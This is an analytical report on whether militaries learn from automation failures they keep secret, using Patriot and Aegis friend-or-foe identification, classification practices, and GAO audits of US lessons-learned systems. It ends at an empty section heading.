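# Whether militaries learn internally from automation failures they keep secret

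## What counts as learning, and what counts as secrecy

Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down aircraft and missiles that arrive too fast for people to react unaided. An automation failure is an event in which an automated function, or people relying on it, produced a harmful or nearly harmful result, whether or not the software worked as specified. Militaries investigate serious failures and keep much of what they find secret, often with good reason, because an account of what fooled a radar would help an enemy fool it again. The dispute is over whether this secrecy stops militaries from learning from their own failures or only stops outsiders from checking whether they have learned. Most of the usable evidence comes from the United States and may not apply elsewhere.

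Suppose that a US Army Patriot battery in the Gulf mistakes a friendly jet for an incoming missile and fires at it. Investigators find that the software's rule for sorting radar tracks is too loose, and the Army classifies their report. Another American battery, in Poland, runs the same software, and its crew will face the same false alarm unless someone rewrites the rule or warns them about it. No journalist can find out whether anyone did. The crew may still learn of the flaw, depending on how the Army distributes the report and who is allowed to read it. This case is invented, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two incidents during the 2003 Iraq war in which Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft, killing three people.

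### How Patriot and Aegis tell friend from enemy

Patriot is a ground-based air defense system. A battery has a radar, a control station where a small crew watches the radar picture, and a set of missile launchers. Aegis does similar work from US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both systems find objects in the air, follow each one as a "track" and guide missiles to intercept it. They can do all of this, including launching the missiles, without human input.

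A crew chooses how much of that sequence to automate, with separate choices for identification and firing. Identification means labeling each track as friend, unknown or hostile. Kahn and colleagues describe the options. In manual identification, an operator assigns the label after looking at the track's position, speed, electronic emissions and answer to a coded radio query. In automatic identification, software assigns the label from much the same inputs. For firing, Patriot has a semi-automatic engagement mode, in which the system picks out and ranks the threatening tracks and a person must order the shot. In its automatic engagement mode, the system fires at any track that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. Aegis crews get equivalent behavior by switching on sets of rules that the Navy calls doctrines. Under "Auto SM" the operator decides whether to fire, while under "Auto-Special"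 the system fires without waiting for an order.

Semi-automatic mode offers less protection than its name suggests. The operator orders the shot, but relies on a label that the software may already have attached, with little time to question it. Preventing another misidentification may therefore mean changing the code, how the Army trains crews to question labels, or the standing instructions on which mode to use. If only the programmers learned of a finding, the crew in Poland could go on trusting the labels as much as before.

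The coded radio query is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. The battery or ship transmits a challenge, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. Mode 4, the older of the two encrypted military versions, dates from the Cold War. It uses a secret key that crews load at both ends and change on a schedule, and the transponder needs the right key to reply correctly. As its encryption aged, an enemy who recorded a genuine challenge might be able to replay it and make friendly aircraft reveal their positions. Mode 5 has stronger encryption and ties its codes to the time of day, so a recorded challenge soon stops working. Its signal is also harder to detect and jam, and it can carry the aircraft's identity number and position. A battery that sends only Mode 5 challenges gets no valid reply from an aircraft equipped only for Mode 4, which is a practical concern when allies upgrade at different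 speeds.

In either mode, a correct reply is good evidence of a friend, but silence is poor evidence of an enemy because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong key. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty, but still told them that with time short and no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

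A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide or, more commonly, friendly fire. On December 6, 2026, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department was replacing "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting," Schroppe reported in *Pentagon drops term 'friendly fire' in favor of 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Anyone searching the records will now need both terms. Two days earlier, an American F-16 had gone down near the Strait of Hormuz after an encounter with another US aircraft. Officials did not explain how the jet came to be targeted, identify the other aircraft, or disclose whether weapons were fired, according to Frank (2026) in *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*. Such silence is normal this early in an inquiry, and it does not indicate what other pilots in the region have heard.

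### From an event to a lasting fix

Several things must happen before a finding makes the crew in Poland any safer. Somebody must notice that the engagement went wrong, which is easy when the missile brings down an aircraft and much harder when it misses or the operator cancels in time. Somebody must report it, and an investigator must record a cause. The record must reach the people who can use it, and they must believe it. The military must then fund the change, make it and check that it works. Finally, the fix must stay in place after everyone who remembers the accident has left, since military staff rotate to new posts every few years.

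In standard usage, a finding is a *lesson identified* once somebody has recorded a cause and a remedy, even if nothing has changed. It becomes a *lesson learned* when equipment, training or procedure has changed and somebody has checked the change in use. NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) defines the terms in nearly the same way. It requires a lesson identified to have a root cause, a recommended remedy and a named authority able to order the remedy, and it defines a lesson learned as an improvement that follows from the remedy, "confirmed by validation when necessary." The words "when necessary" allow a headquarters to decide that a fix needs no check. Skipping the check is risky with automated weapons, because a software change that cures one misidentification can cause another.

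In NATO's procedure, the authority that receives a lesson identified may approve it or merely "note" it. Approval means accepting the lesson, and it also requires leaders to commit resources and assign someone to do the work. A noted lesson goes into an archive, and users can retrieve it only with help from the managers of the lessons database. A finding can disappear from view this way even when no secrecy rule applies. The American equivalent, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program*, has five phases, from discovery to dissemination. Having such a procedure does not prove that a military uses it, and *Battlefield Knowledge and Barracks Reality* (2025), a study of the Netherlands army, distinguishes "administrative" adoption of a lessons process from adoption by people who have absorbed it.

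Maintaining a fix gets less attention than making one. UKRA (2024), the British government's academy for emergency planners, calls this stage embedding, which means monitoring whether people retain a change until it becomes habit. NATO's formal process ends earlier, once the lesson has been shared with those concerned. A software fix survives staff turnover if the next version keeps it, but a fix in training or procedure lasts only as long as someone keeps teaching it. The office responsible for keeping lessons can also close. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) assigns US Joint Forces Command to keep a joint database on the causes of friendly fire. The Pentagon closed that command within months, and a 2019 amendment left the assignment unchanged. Another office may well have inherited the database, but the assignment doesn't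 identify it.

When a failure recurs after a secret investigation, secrecy is only one possible cause. Organizations that publish everything also repeat failures, because people disbelieve the findings, lack the money to act on them, or forget them. To attribute a recurrence to secrecy, a researcher has to show where the finding stopped being passed on, and that it stopped there because someone withheld it.

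### Five kinds of withholding

"Secrecy" is a loose word for at least five practices, and each shuts out a different set of people.

| Practice | What it is | Who cannot see the finding | Who still can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Legal restriction of information to people with a clearance and a need to know | The public; staff without a clearance or a need to know | Cleared crews, engineers and commanders whose work requires it |
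| Special access program | A classified program with its own access list and controls beyond those of its classification level | Anyone off the list, whatever their clearance | People on the list; some members of Congress |
| Safety privilege | The rule that statements given to a military safety investigation do not serve for discipline or public release | The public, courts and disciplinary boards | Safety staff and the people they brief |
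| Releasability limit | A decision that a named ally may not have certain classified information | That ally's forces | Cleared members of one's own forces |
| Concealment | Hiding or falsifying a failure | Superiors entitled to know, and everyone who relies on them | Those who hid it |

Ordinary classification and a limit on release to allies do not legally bar the American crew in Poland from learning about a failure. A special access list or concealment of the failure would keep them from finding out. Safety privilege might also do so, depending on who gets the briefing.

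Classification in the United States rests on *Executive Order 13526*. *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the federal office that oversees the classification system, still treats the order as the governing rule. The order sets three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Top Secret is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Patriot operators need a Secret clearance to do their job, so they can legally read a Secret report once someone decides that they need it. They may still never see it, either because nobody makes that decision or because the report is on a network they never use.

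Special access programs deliberately keep insiders out. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) traces the designation to a 1972 Pentagon regulation. The Pentagon later applied the designation to its stealth aircraft. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has described programs subdivided into compartments, sub-compartments and projects. An engineer with access to one program therefore cannot see another's records, even if both programs bought the same faulty component. The government may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists, but it keeps the existence of an "unacknowledged" one secret. A "waived" program is exempt from normal reporting to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defense committees may be told about it.

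Pentagon officials have conceded that such controls hinder their own side. Breaking Defense's *DoD 'completely rewrites' classification policy for secret space programs* (2024) reported that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had approved a policy requiring a technical reason before a space program could have special access status. ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs* quoted Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, as saying that moving anything from that level down to Top Secret "brings massive value to the warfighter." He was talking about access to space programs in general, not to failure reports. Still, a move down to Top Secret releases nothing to the public, so the gain he described can only go to people who already hold clearances.

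Safety privilege is harder to classify. After a fratricide, US forces run two separate inquiries. The legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and public disclosure. The safety investigation is meant only to prevent a repeat, and its investigators may promise witnesses that their statements will stay confidential. Under the Department of Defense's mishap instruction, nobody may use those statements, or the safety board's findings and recommendations, to punish anyone or to decide who pays. The public may therefore get an account of the facts from the legal investigation while the safety board's analysis stays private.

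The same rule has kept findings from people in uniform. The Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Safety announces updated guidance for maintenance NDAs* says that privileged information stays within safety channels "even within DoD," and that aircraft maintainers used to receive it only ad hoc. In August 2024 all maintainers began to get regular briefings, as aircrews had for years, on condition that they sign a nondisclosure agreement. A spokeswoman told Air Force Times, for *Air Force maintainers will learn more about mishaps but can't share it* (2024), that the old arrangement had left a "gap in our hazard and mishap mitigation effort." A safety center can circulate privileged findings more widely if it removes names, dates and places from the report. But the mishap instruction forbids this when the event is too well known to disguise, as the shootdown of a friendly jet often would be. An urgent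 warning to crews can go out sooner, once the regional commander has endorsed it.

Limits on releasing findings to allies don't stop a military's own forces from learning, but allies fire into the same airspace. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles, which CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed. In either case, an American finding about the cause would do little good if Kuwaiti crews could not read it. The US military departments may share privileged safety information with an allied safety agency that has similar aircraft or systems, under an agreement that binds the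 ally to protect it and to give similar information in return, but they never share confidential witness statements.

No rule authorizes concealment. If a crew logs a near miss as an equipment fault, nobody gets to decide who should see the finding, and even a general with every clearance won't learn of it. Lawful secrecy can make concealment easier because fewer people are in a position to notice it. Ben Rich ran Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that built the F-117 stealth fighter under extreme secrecy. He accepted secrecy to protect technology, but in his memoirs, which Collier quotes, he objected to it "as a means to cover up mistakes."

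## Three competing claims about secrecy and learning

People who disagree about military secrecy usually rely on one of three claims. Each is easier to test when written out as premises and a conclusion.

The *blockage claim* is that secrecy stops militaries from learning.

1. A fix happens and lasts only if the finding behind it reaches everyone who designs, buys, operates or maintains similar equipment.
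2. Secrecy keeps the finding from many of those people.
3. So secret failures tend to go unfixed and to recur.

The *scrutiny claim* is that secrecy only stops outsiders from checking.

1. The people who can fix a fault have the clearance to read about it.
2. Witnesses speak more frankly when they know their words will stay private, so investigators find out more.
3. So secrecy does no harm to learning and may help it.

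The *neglect claim* is that secrecy makes little difference either way.

1. Findings usually reach the people who could act on them, secret or not.
2. Those people often fail to act, because they lack money, have other priorities or forget.
3. So most repeated failures would have happened without secrecy too.

Much of the theory behind these claims comes from research on nuclear weapons, space shuttles and aircraft carriers, so it applies only partly to automated weapons.

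### How far a finding has to travel

A correction to the code may need only a few engineers, while a change in training has to reach every crew, so not every fix needs wide circulation. The claim that secrecy blocks learning is most plausible where several organizations run similar equipment and each sees only its own failures.

Soviet nuclear power may have been such a case. *Secrecy and safety in complex technological systems* (2021), a blog post, quotes the historian Richard Rhodes on the views of Stanislav Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist and Belarusian leader. The Soviet Union designed its reactors to make plutonium for weapons as well as electricity, and so kept them secret. Shushkevich thought that without this secrecy, managers might have told other stations about problems and made the reactors safer before the Chernobyl disaster. That is a judgment about what might have happened,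 and open industries also fail to share lessons. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The incident wasn't classified, yet the operators at Three Mile Island were never told of the lesson and made much the same mistake eighteen months later.

The blog post also cites a 1988 space shuttle flight that carried a classified satellite. Something damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles during launch, and because of the secrecy the crew could send down only poor, encrypted pictures of the damage. The post suggests that a fuller examination of what happened might have helped save the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam insulation hit its wing at launch. But NASA had plenty of other warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who worked on the official Columbia report, recounts in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that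 foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA kept defining it as an acceptable risk. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for detailed images from military satellites, and NASA managers turned them down.

### Information that nobody has classified

Vaughan came to the subject after she was invited in December 1985 to write a paper on secrecy in organizations, according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. A month later the shuttle Challenger exploded. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built its booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold might stop the rubber O-ring seals from working. Managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts.

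Vaughan's explanation includes *structural secrecy*, which she defines in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006) as the way an organization's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings for years. After each incident, the engineers closest to the problem examined the damage and judged it tolerable, and each judgment became the starting point for the next. They reported up the hierarchy that the seals were safe enough. NASA held a four-level review before every launch, open to all and meant to be adversarial. No rule kept the evidence from the reviewers or the safety staff, but both groups depended on the same engineers for their information.

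Zegart argues in *Implementing Change* that in intelligence agencies, the formal secrecy of classification compounds structural secrecy by dividing up information further. She also shows how much information structure alone can hide, using an example from the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond. In it, an agency watches three kinds of terrorist group in three regions, and nine analysts report whether activity is increasing.

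| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda affiliates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran affiliates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffiliated groups | Yes | No | No |

Suppose an agency has three bureaus with three analysts each. A bureau chief alerts the director if at least two of the bureau's analysts say yes, and the director warns the president if at least two bureaus raise an alert. If the bureaus cover regions, only Region A's chief raises an alert, and the president gets no warning. If they cover types of group, the al-Qaeda and Iran bureaus both raise alerts, and the president gets a warning. The nine analysts' reports are the same in both cases, and everyone is honest. An army that sorts Patriot false alarms by region could likewise miss a pattern that would be clear if it sorted them by software version.

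Findings circulate narrowly even without secrecy, which complicates all three claims. Secrecy narrows circulation further, as the blockage claim requires, but it is responsible only for the harm it adds. Measuring that harm means comparing secret programs with open ones of similar size and structure. The scrutiny and neglect claims both assume that findings reach the people who could use them, which a clearance alone does not ensure.

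### Reasons to keep a failure quiet

Structural secrecy can arise without bad faith. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, looks at organizations whose members also have reasons to hide or explain away their failures. It uses Cold War near misses with American nuclear weapons to compare two theories. *High reliability theory* holds that a well-run organization can operate hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, partly by learning from its errors. *Normal accident theory*, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread too fast to stop.

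Sagan concluded that political maneuvering, cover-ups and incomprehension had limited what people learned from the near misses. Leaders who will have to answer for an accident prefer an explanation that spares the organization, and they can usually blame operator error. Operators who expect blame then report less. According to the psychologist James Reason (1997), this can lead to responses such as "write another procedure" and "blame and train," which may relieve anxiety without making the next accident less likely. Sagan counts secrecy as a further obstacle, since one unit may never hear of another's accident. Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to challenge a convenient explanation.

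All this weakens the scrutiny claim's premise about frankness. A radar operator who has misidentified an aircraft may worry about the newspapers, but he probably worries more about his own commander, who can read the report even if it is classified. A promise not to punish him addresses that worry, and a military can make that promise whether or not it later publishes the finding. The premise therefore supports non-punitive reporting and safety privilege much more than it supports classification.

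### Learning without publicity on aircraft carriers

Some military organizations learn without outsiders reading their reports. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two US Navy carriers, *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*, through training and across the Pacific. The flight deck worked remarkably well, even though nearly the whole crew of a carrier changed every forty months or so and little of what they knew about running the ship as a whole was in writing.

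Lessons spread as senior enlisted sailors moved between similar ships and officers brought experience from other carriers. Sailors also shared what had gone wrong and what had worked through what the Navy calls "sea stories." The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior, and nobody penalized him if he was wrong. Todd La Porte, one of the three researchers, later generalized from such cases in his chapter of *NASA Cultures*, writing that highly reliable organizations reward people for finding and reporting errors, including their own, without immediately assigning blame.

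None of this depends on the public knowing anything, which is good evidence for the scrutiny claim. But it does depend on sailors being free to discuss their work with the next crew. Special access programs forbid that, so an engineer who moves from one to another can't tell new colleagues what happened in the last one. The carrier study therefore fits the scrutiny claim for ordinary classification and the blockage claim for compartmented programs. Secret organizations can sometimes loosen their own rules. Borpujari (2021) argues that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, benefited from "open secrecy," the deliberate sharing of some secret-related information with people only partly on the inside. That study was about invention, though, and people are usually more willing to share a good idea than their own mistake.

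Carriers may also be an easy case for catching errors. As many as a dozen people might be monitoring the settings of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, so an error there had many chances of being noticed, while a wrong label on a radar track may have only one or two. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original research covered subunits, such as flight operations, that may not represent the larger organization. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) go further and argue that the research's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

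La Porte also wrote that reliable organizations need external "watchers" with full, credible and current information, whose pressure makes spending on safety seem legitimate. The watchers can be officials rather than the public. On carriers, nuclear engineering officers had to report problems to a central office in Washington as well as to their captain. Congressional committees and inspectors general can play the same part if they have clearances. If La Porte is right, though, outside scrutiny is part of what makes an organization learn, and secrecy that blocks it will eventually block learning too.

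### Known faults that nobody fixes

NASA's record after Challenger is the best support for the neglect claim. A presidential commission held public hearings and published its findings in 1986. It told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over every safety body in the agency. NASA opened the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, funded by the activities it was supposed to oversee. Funding rose after the accident and then fell, and NASA cut its safety staff again. When Columbia broke up seventeen years after Challenger, investigators found that the organizational causes of the earlier accident were still there. Vaughan had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her 1996 book on Challenger.

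Publishing the findings was not enough, but some of what NASA failed to learn was never in the commission's report. Vaughan points out that the commission attributed pressure on the launch schedule to NASA alone and left out the White House and congressional budget decisions behind it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a different explanation in *Machine Failing* (2024). He argues that known faults persist in military software because of how the Pentagon has usually bought it. Under the "waterfall" model, officials and a contractor fix the requirements before the contractor designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in sequence. The people who will use it give feedback mostly during testing, when the basic design is too expensive to change, so the military fields the system and leaves its crews to cope. Ding cites a study of military aviation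 mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, before any operator had used the equipment.

He describes three ways this process can lead to an accident. Developers who have little contact with users design confusing displays and controls. They also fail to anticipate how crews will use the system in the field. When testing or use reveals a hazard, the hazard remains because redesign is expensive. He applies the argument to Patriot, Aegis and a destroyer's steering software.

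The last of these routes fits the neglect claim well. Everyone concerned may know about the fault and have the clearance to discuss it, yet it remains because of how the contract works. The other two routes are harder to fit, because the useful information arrives too late or never. Ding also observes that military officers usually staff the boards of inquiry, and that they tend to avoid the design process so as not to implicate senior procurement officials. The board may then recommend more crew training when the fault lies in the software. In such a case, the important finding is lost because nobody recorded it, not because money was lacking.

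A more basic objection to the neglect claim is that secrecy may be one of the causes of neglect. Officials decide what to fund partly by asking who will complain. In *Learning from Past Disasters, Preventing Future Ones*, Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, says he came to believe from his time in government that top officials generally put reelection, or avoiding condemnation for past actions, ahead of safety. This is the opinion of one highly critical insider, but if he was even partly right, officials will find it easy to postpone fixing a fault that no voter or reporter can see. NASA's experience suggests that publicity can bring in money for repairs, but that the effect wears off.

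### What an observer could see

The claims lead to different expectations about which failures recur and what the files will show.

| Claim | What an observer should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blockage | The same fault recurs in programs whose staff could not read the earlier report, but not in programs whose staff could | The fault recurs just as often among people who had the report |
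| Scrutiny | Militaries fix secret failures as often and as quickly as published ones | Fixes arrive only after a leak, a hearing or an outside audit |
| Neglect | Internal papers described the fault before it recurred, and the people able to fix it had read them | The people able to fix it never received the finding |

Neither kind of recurrence is easy to interpret. If the same software fault appears in two special access programs, the secrecy between them may be to blame, but the programs probably also have different contractors, budgets and managers, so the lesson might not have spread even without secrecy. A useful comparison would be two unclassified programs that are just as separate. If faults recur between them at the same rate, classification contributes little to the recurrence.

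An old memo describing the fault shows only that its author knew about it. To support the neglect claim, a researcher also needs evidence that the memo reached someone with the power to act, such as a reply or a rejected request for funds. If the memo sat in another department's files, where anyone could have read it but nobody did, it is a case of structural secrecy. If a rule stopped someone who could have acted on the memo from opening it, the case supports the blockage claim. All three can happen in the same military, even in the same program.

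The evidence also has a selection problem, because secret learning that works leaves little public trace. But when engineers don't correct a fault, people may die, and families, reporters and legislators start asking questions. Suppose a military has 100 secret failures, fixes 90 for good and lets 10 recur. If three of the fixes and six of the recurrences become public, a researcher who sees only those nine cases will conclude that two-thirds of secret failures recur, when the true figure is one in ten.

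Successful corrections can be missing from internal records too. On the carriers, arresting-gear engines control the cables that stop landing aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one engine setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences. They could not say how often crews made an error and caught it, because the Navy did not require reports of those cases and nobody documented them.

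Secrecy can also hide failures to learn. A fault that recurs inside a special access program, and harms nobody outside it, may never become public. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, notes that the full record is still secret. Schlosser obtained one document that listed at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, including 32 serious accidents. A list like that gives researchers a total to work from instead of only the famous cases. To work out how often the military learned from the incidents, they would also need the follow-up file on each one, including the unremarkable ones where the fix worked.

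## How military lessons-learned systems work and where they lose lessons

The American armed forces have a formal system for tracking a finding from the event that revealed a problem until the problem is fixed. Auditors have criticized this system and its predecessors since 1979, mostly after reviewing ordinary exercises and operations rather than secret programs. Their reports therefore show how a military can lose lessons that its people were allowed to read.

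The system is the Joint Lessons Learned Program, which covers all the services. *Lessons about Lessons* (Thomas and Schultz, 2015) tells its history. Thomas had been a deputy director on the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Schultz was one of the program's analysts. Until 1986 the Joint Chiefs had no authority to make the services share lessons. The Goldwater-Nichols Act, passed that year, gave the chairman more authority, and the Joint Staff opened a lessons center with a database. But the services and commands kept building their own systems. There were more than 30 by January 2008, when the Pentagon launched the Joint Lessons Learned Information System to replace them all. Seven months later, about half of the military organizations that had installed it were using it to some degree.

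### The five phases

Suppose a Patriot battery misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile during an exercise, and the crew cancels the shot in time. The false alarm would go through the five phases of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's lessons-learned program roughly as follows.

| Phase | What should happen | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Somebody records the false alarm as an "observation" | The crew, exercise observers or a visiting collection team |
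| Validation | Somebody checks that the observation is accurate and matters to others | Lessons staff and technical experts, usually at the unit's command |
| Resolution | An office takes on the problem and changes the code, the training or the standing instructions | The commander, or a higher office if the fix is beyond the commander's power |
| Evaluation | Somebody checks in later exercises or operations that the false alarm has stopped | The office that owns the fix, with the units that use it |
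| Dissemination | Other batteries can find the record and the remedy | Lessons staff, through the joint database |

"Validation" here means checking the observation before anyone acts on it. NATO uses the word to mean checking that the fix works, and American auditors used it the same way in the 1990s. The joint program calls that step "evaluation".

In the first phase, regional commands such as CENTCOM must enter suitable observations in the joint database within 45 days after an event ends, according to *Ukraine* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

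A problem is easiest to resolve when the commander can order the fix, for instance by changing the instruction on which firing mode to use. Changing Patriot's software takes money and engineers that no regional commander controls, so someone has to refer the problem to a more senior office, and that office has to accept it. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Joint Staff formed a committee of senior officers for such cases. Thomas and Schultz recount that its job was to review progress every quarter on problems the regional commander could not solve alone.

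The database can also hold classified findings. It has separate versions for the military's unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, according to Logtool's *DLA Joint Lessons Learned Info System JLLIS*, a third-party reference page. Cleared officers who work all day on the unclassified network may therefore never come across the Secret entries.

Even unclassified entries are not public. Users need a military email address to open the Marine Corps lessons site and its after-action reports, according to Marine Corps University's *Where can I find the Marine Corps Center for Lessons Learned (MCCLL)*. Units write these reports after an exercise or operation. A manufacturer's engineer without such an address can't open them there, but may be the person best placed to fix a fault they describe.

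### Lessons that never leave the unit

For GAO's *Military Training* (1995), auditors spent a year reading the services' regulations and lessons databases and interviewing program managers, training-center staff and unit leaders. For the Army, they relied mostly on an earlier audit. They found that many lessons were discovered but went no further. Marine Corps units had to send in a report after each exercise at the Corps' main training center, but the lessons office received only about half of these reports. One Air Force command collected only five lessons in 1991 from its units' many exercises and operations, because the units didn't have the right software.

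An air wing under that command did not know the command had a lessons program. The wing kept its own database, and one entry described the kind of failure at issue in this report. Radar systems had identified friendly aircraft as hostile, other aircraft then treated them as threats, and the confusion disrupted an air strike mission. GAO thought other wings could have used the information, but it didn't reach them because nobody had told the wing to send it in.

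The Air Force's main training center for fighter units had similar material. Observers there recorded that controllers aboard radar planes and escort pilots had marked friendly aircraft as enemies because they did not know which aircraft belonged to the strike force. They also recorded repeated fratricides in exercises, some because pilots had failed to check or select the right IFF codes. The center stored these lessons in a database that the other major Air Force commands could not use.

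Thirty years later, GAO found much the same problem in the American effort to train Ukrainian soldiers. More than 30 Army organizations took part, but only about half submitted anything to the joint database between October 2023 and April 2024. The group that ran most of the training in Germany entered nothing in the first three months of 2024. Auditors read 26 of the documents governing the effort, and only three mentioned the importance of recording observations in the database. Some units may not have known that they were required to do so.

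Staff turnover made this worse. A new task force took over the training every nine months, and each one changed the method for assessing it. One task force had its predecessor's form but chose not to use it as a model. The results were hard to compare over time, so a weakness that lasted through several rotations could easily have looked new to each task force. The sailors on *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson* also changed constantly, but they carried their knowledge to the next ship, while the task forces' knowledge was supposed to be in files that did not match.

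A commander can also hold a lesson back without classifying it. Thomas and Schultz observe that members of a command usually share freely with each other but find it harder to share failures with outsiders. In early 2003, Joint Forces Command assembled a team of more than 30 officers to record lessons from inside CENTCOM's headquarters during the Iraq war. To get the team access, the head of Joint Forces Command had to assure CENTCOM's commander that it was there only to support him and had no hidden agenda. Other commands could not use the findings until the team's report was approved for release outside CENTCOM.

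Because of the bargain, commands that were supporting CENTCOM at the time had to wait for lessons they might have used sooner. But it also let the team observe events closely as they happened. After its release, the report won top leaders' support for larger repairs and led to the committee of senior officers. In this case, a period of privacy seems to have helped the military learn, but only because the report was eventually released.

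### Lessons that nobody can find

Recording a lesson does little good if people don't look for it. One Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons in its database, but in 1994 its units sent it only about one request a week. Some units did not know the database existed. Marines told GAO they knew of nobody in their units who had used the Marine Corps database, because nobody had trained them on it. Navy staff said they were too busy and lacked the skill to find anything quickly.

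Senior officials had trouble too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Secretary of Defense asked what American forces had learned in earlier years about combating terrorism. According to Thomas and Schultz, staff searched the joint database, asked the whole force for more, and about three months later delivered an answer that was not considered adequate.

The database that replaced it in 2008 was supposed to be easier to use. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) examined its use for one subject, the contractors who supply forces in the field. Regional commands and the Army used the database to varying degrees, and hardly anybody shared lessons about contractors through it. It had no label for the subject and no set place for such lessons, so searching for them was of little use. The Joint Staff created a shared area for them late in 2015 and later a standard format for titles.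 The audit did not directly address weapons, but a Patriot officer looking for false alarms would depend on the same kind of labels, and two units may describe the same fault in different words.

The F-35 fighter is a closer comparison, because three services fly versions of one highly automated aircraft. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2018) is the public part of a classified audit of the first U.S. F-35s stationed overseas, in Japan. Auditors checked how the Marine Corps distributed its F-35 reports against the joint program's guidelines, and interviewed officials from the program office and all three services. The Marines recorded their lessons on their own website, but relied on personal relationships and phone calls to colleagues to share them with the Air Force and Navy.

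The Pentagon agreed that the F-35 program office should share lessons formally. Officials then told GAO that each service already had a good system that members of the other services could use, but that few people knew how to get access. In December 2019 they were building a common database and expected to finish it in 2020. In 2021 they reported considerable progress without giving details. By the summer of 2022 officials were disputing who in the department should be responsible, and GAO kept the recommendation open. Clearance rules don't explain this delay, since by the officials' own account the services could already read each other's lessons.

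Phone calls are a decent way to pass on a lesson, because the caller can explain what the written report left out and the listener can ask questions. But a call reaches only people the caller knows, and it leaves no record for whoever takes over the job.

### Problems that everyone had written down

Some lessons were recorded but changed nothing. The best-known complaint about this came from the Air Force, in a 1993 report on Operation Restore Hope, the American intervention in Somalia. "Almost every problem occurring during Operation Restore Hope has already been documented," the Air Force wrote in a passage that GAO quoted. The Air Force blamed a continuing failure to fix known problems.

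GAO's other examples follow the same pattern. During the Gulf War, the services had trouble sending each other air tasking orders, which tell aircrews what to fly and when. Mistakes in sending them can lead to friendly fire. The problem recurred during operations in Haiti in 1994. Navy records going back at least to 1989 showed crews misusing the codes that identify friendly forces. Joint Staff officials said that a lack of training on their transport planning system had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s.

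The Defense Department told GAO that many of these findings resulted from how the services and the Joint Staff had prioritized limited resources. This amounts to the neglect claim, but it explains only part of what the auditors found. Officials can't decide against funding a fix for a radar fault if they have never heard of the fault. Recording a problem in a database, as happened with the problems in Somalia, does not show that anyone with a budget had read about it.

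Most of the services had no good way to tell which problems mattered most. Only the Army routinely analyzed its lessons for trends. The Navy did not enter a lesson if a similar one was already in its database. This avoided duplicates but left out evidence that earlier fixes had failed. If ten ships misused the same identification codes, the database could hold a single entry, and the problem would look like an isolated mistake.

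Follow-up was also weak. The Navy did not require anyone to check that a fix worked, and not all of the services that did had set up procedures for it. The department argued that regional commanders could sometimes confirm a fix without testing it. GAO accepted this but found that commanders seldom tested their fixes in planned exercises. It suggested this might be one reason the same problems kept returning.

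### The Center for Army Lessons Learned

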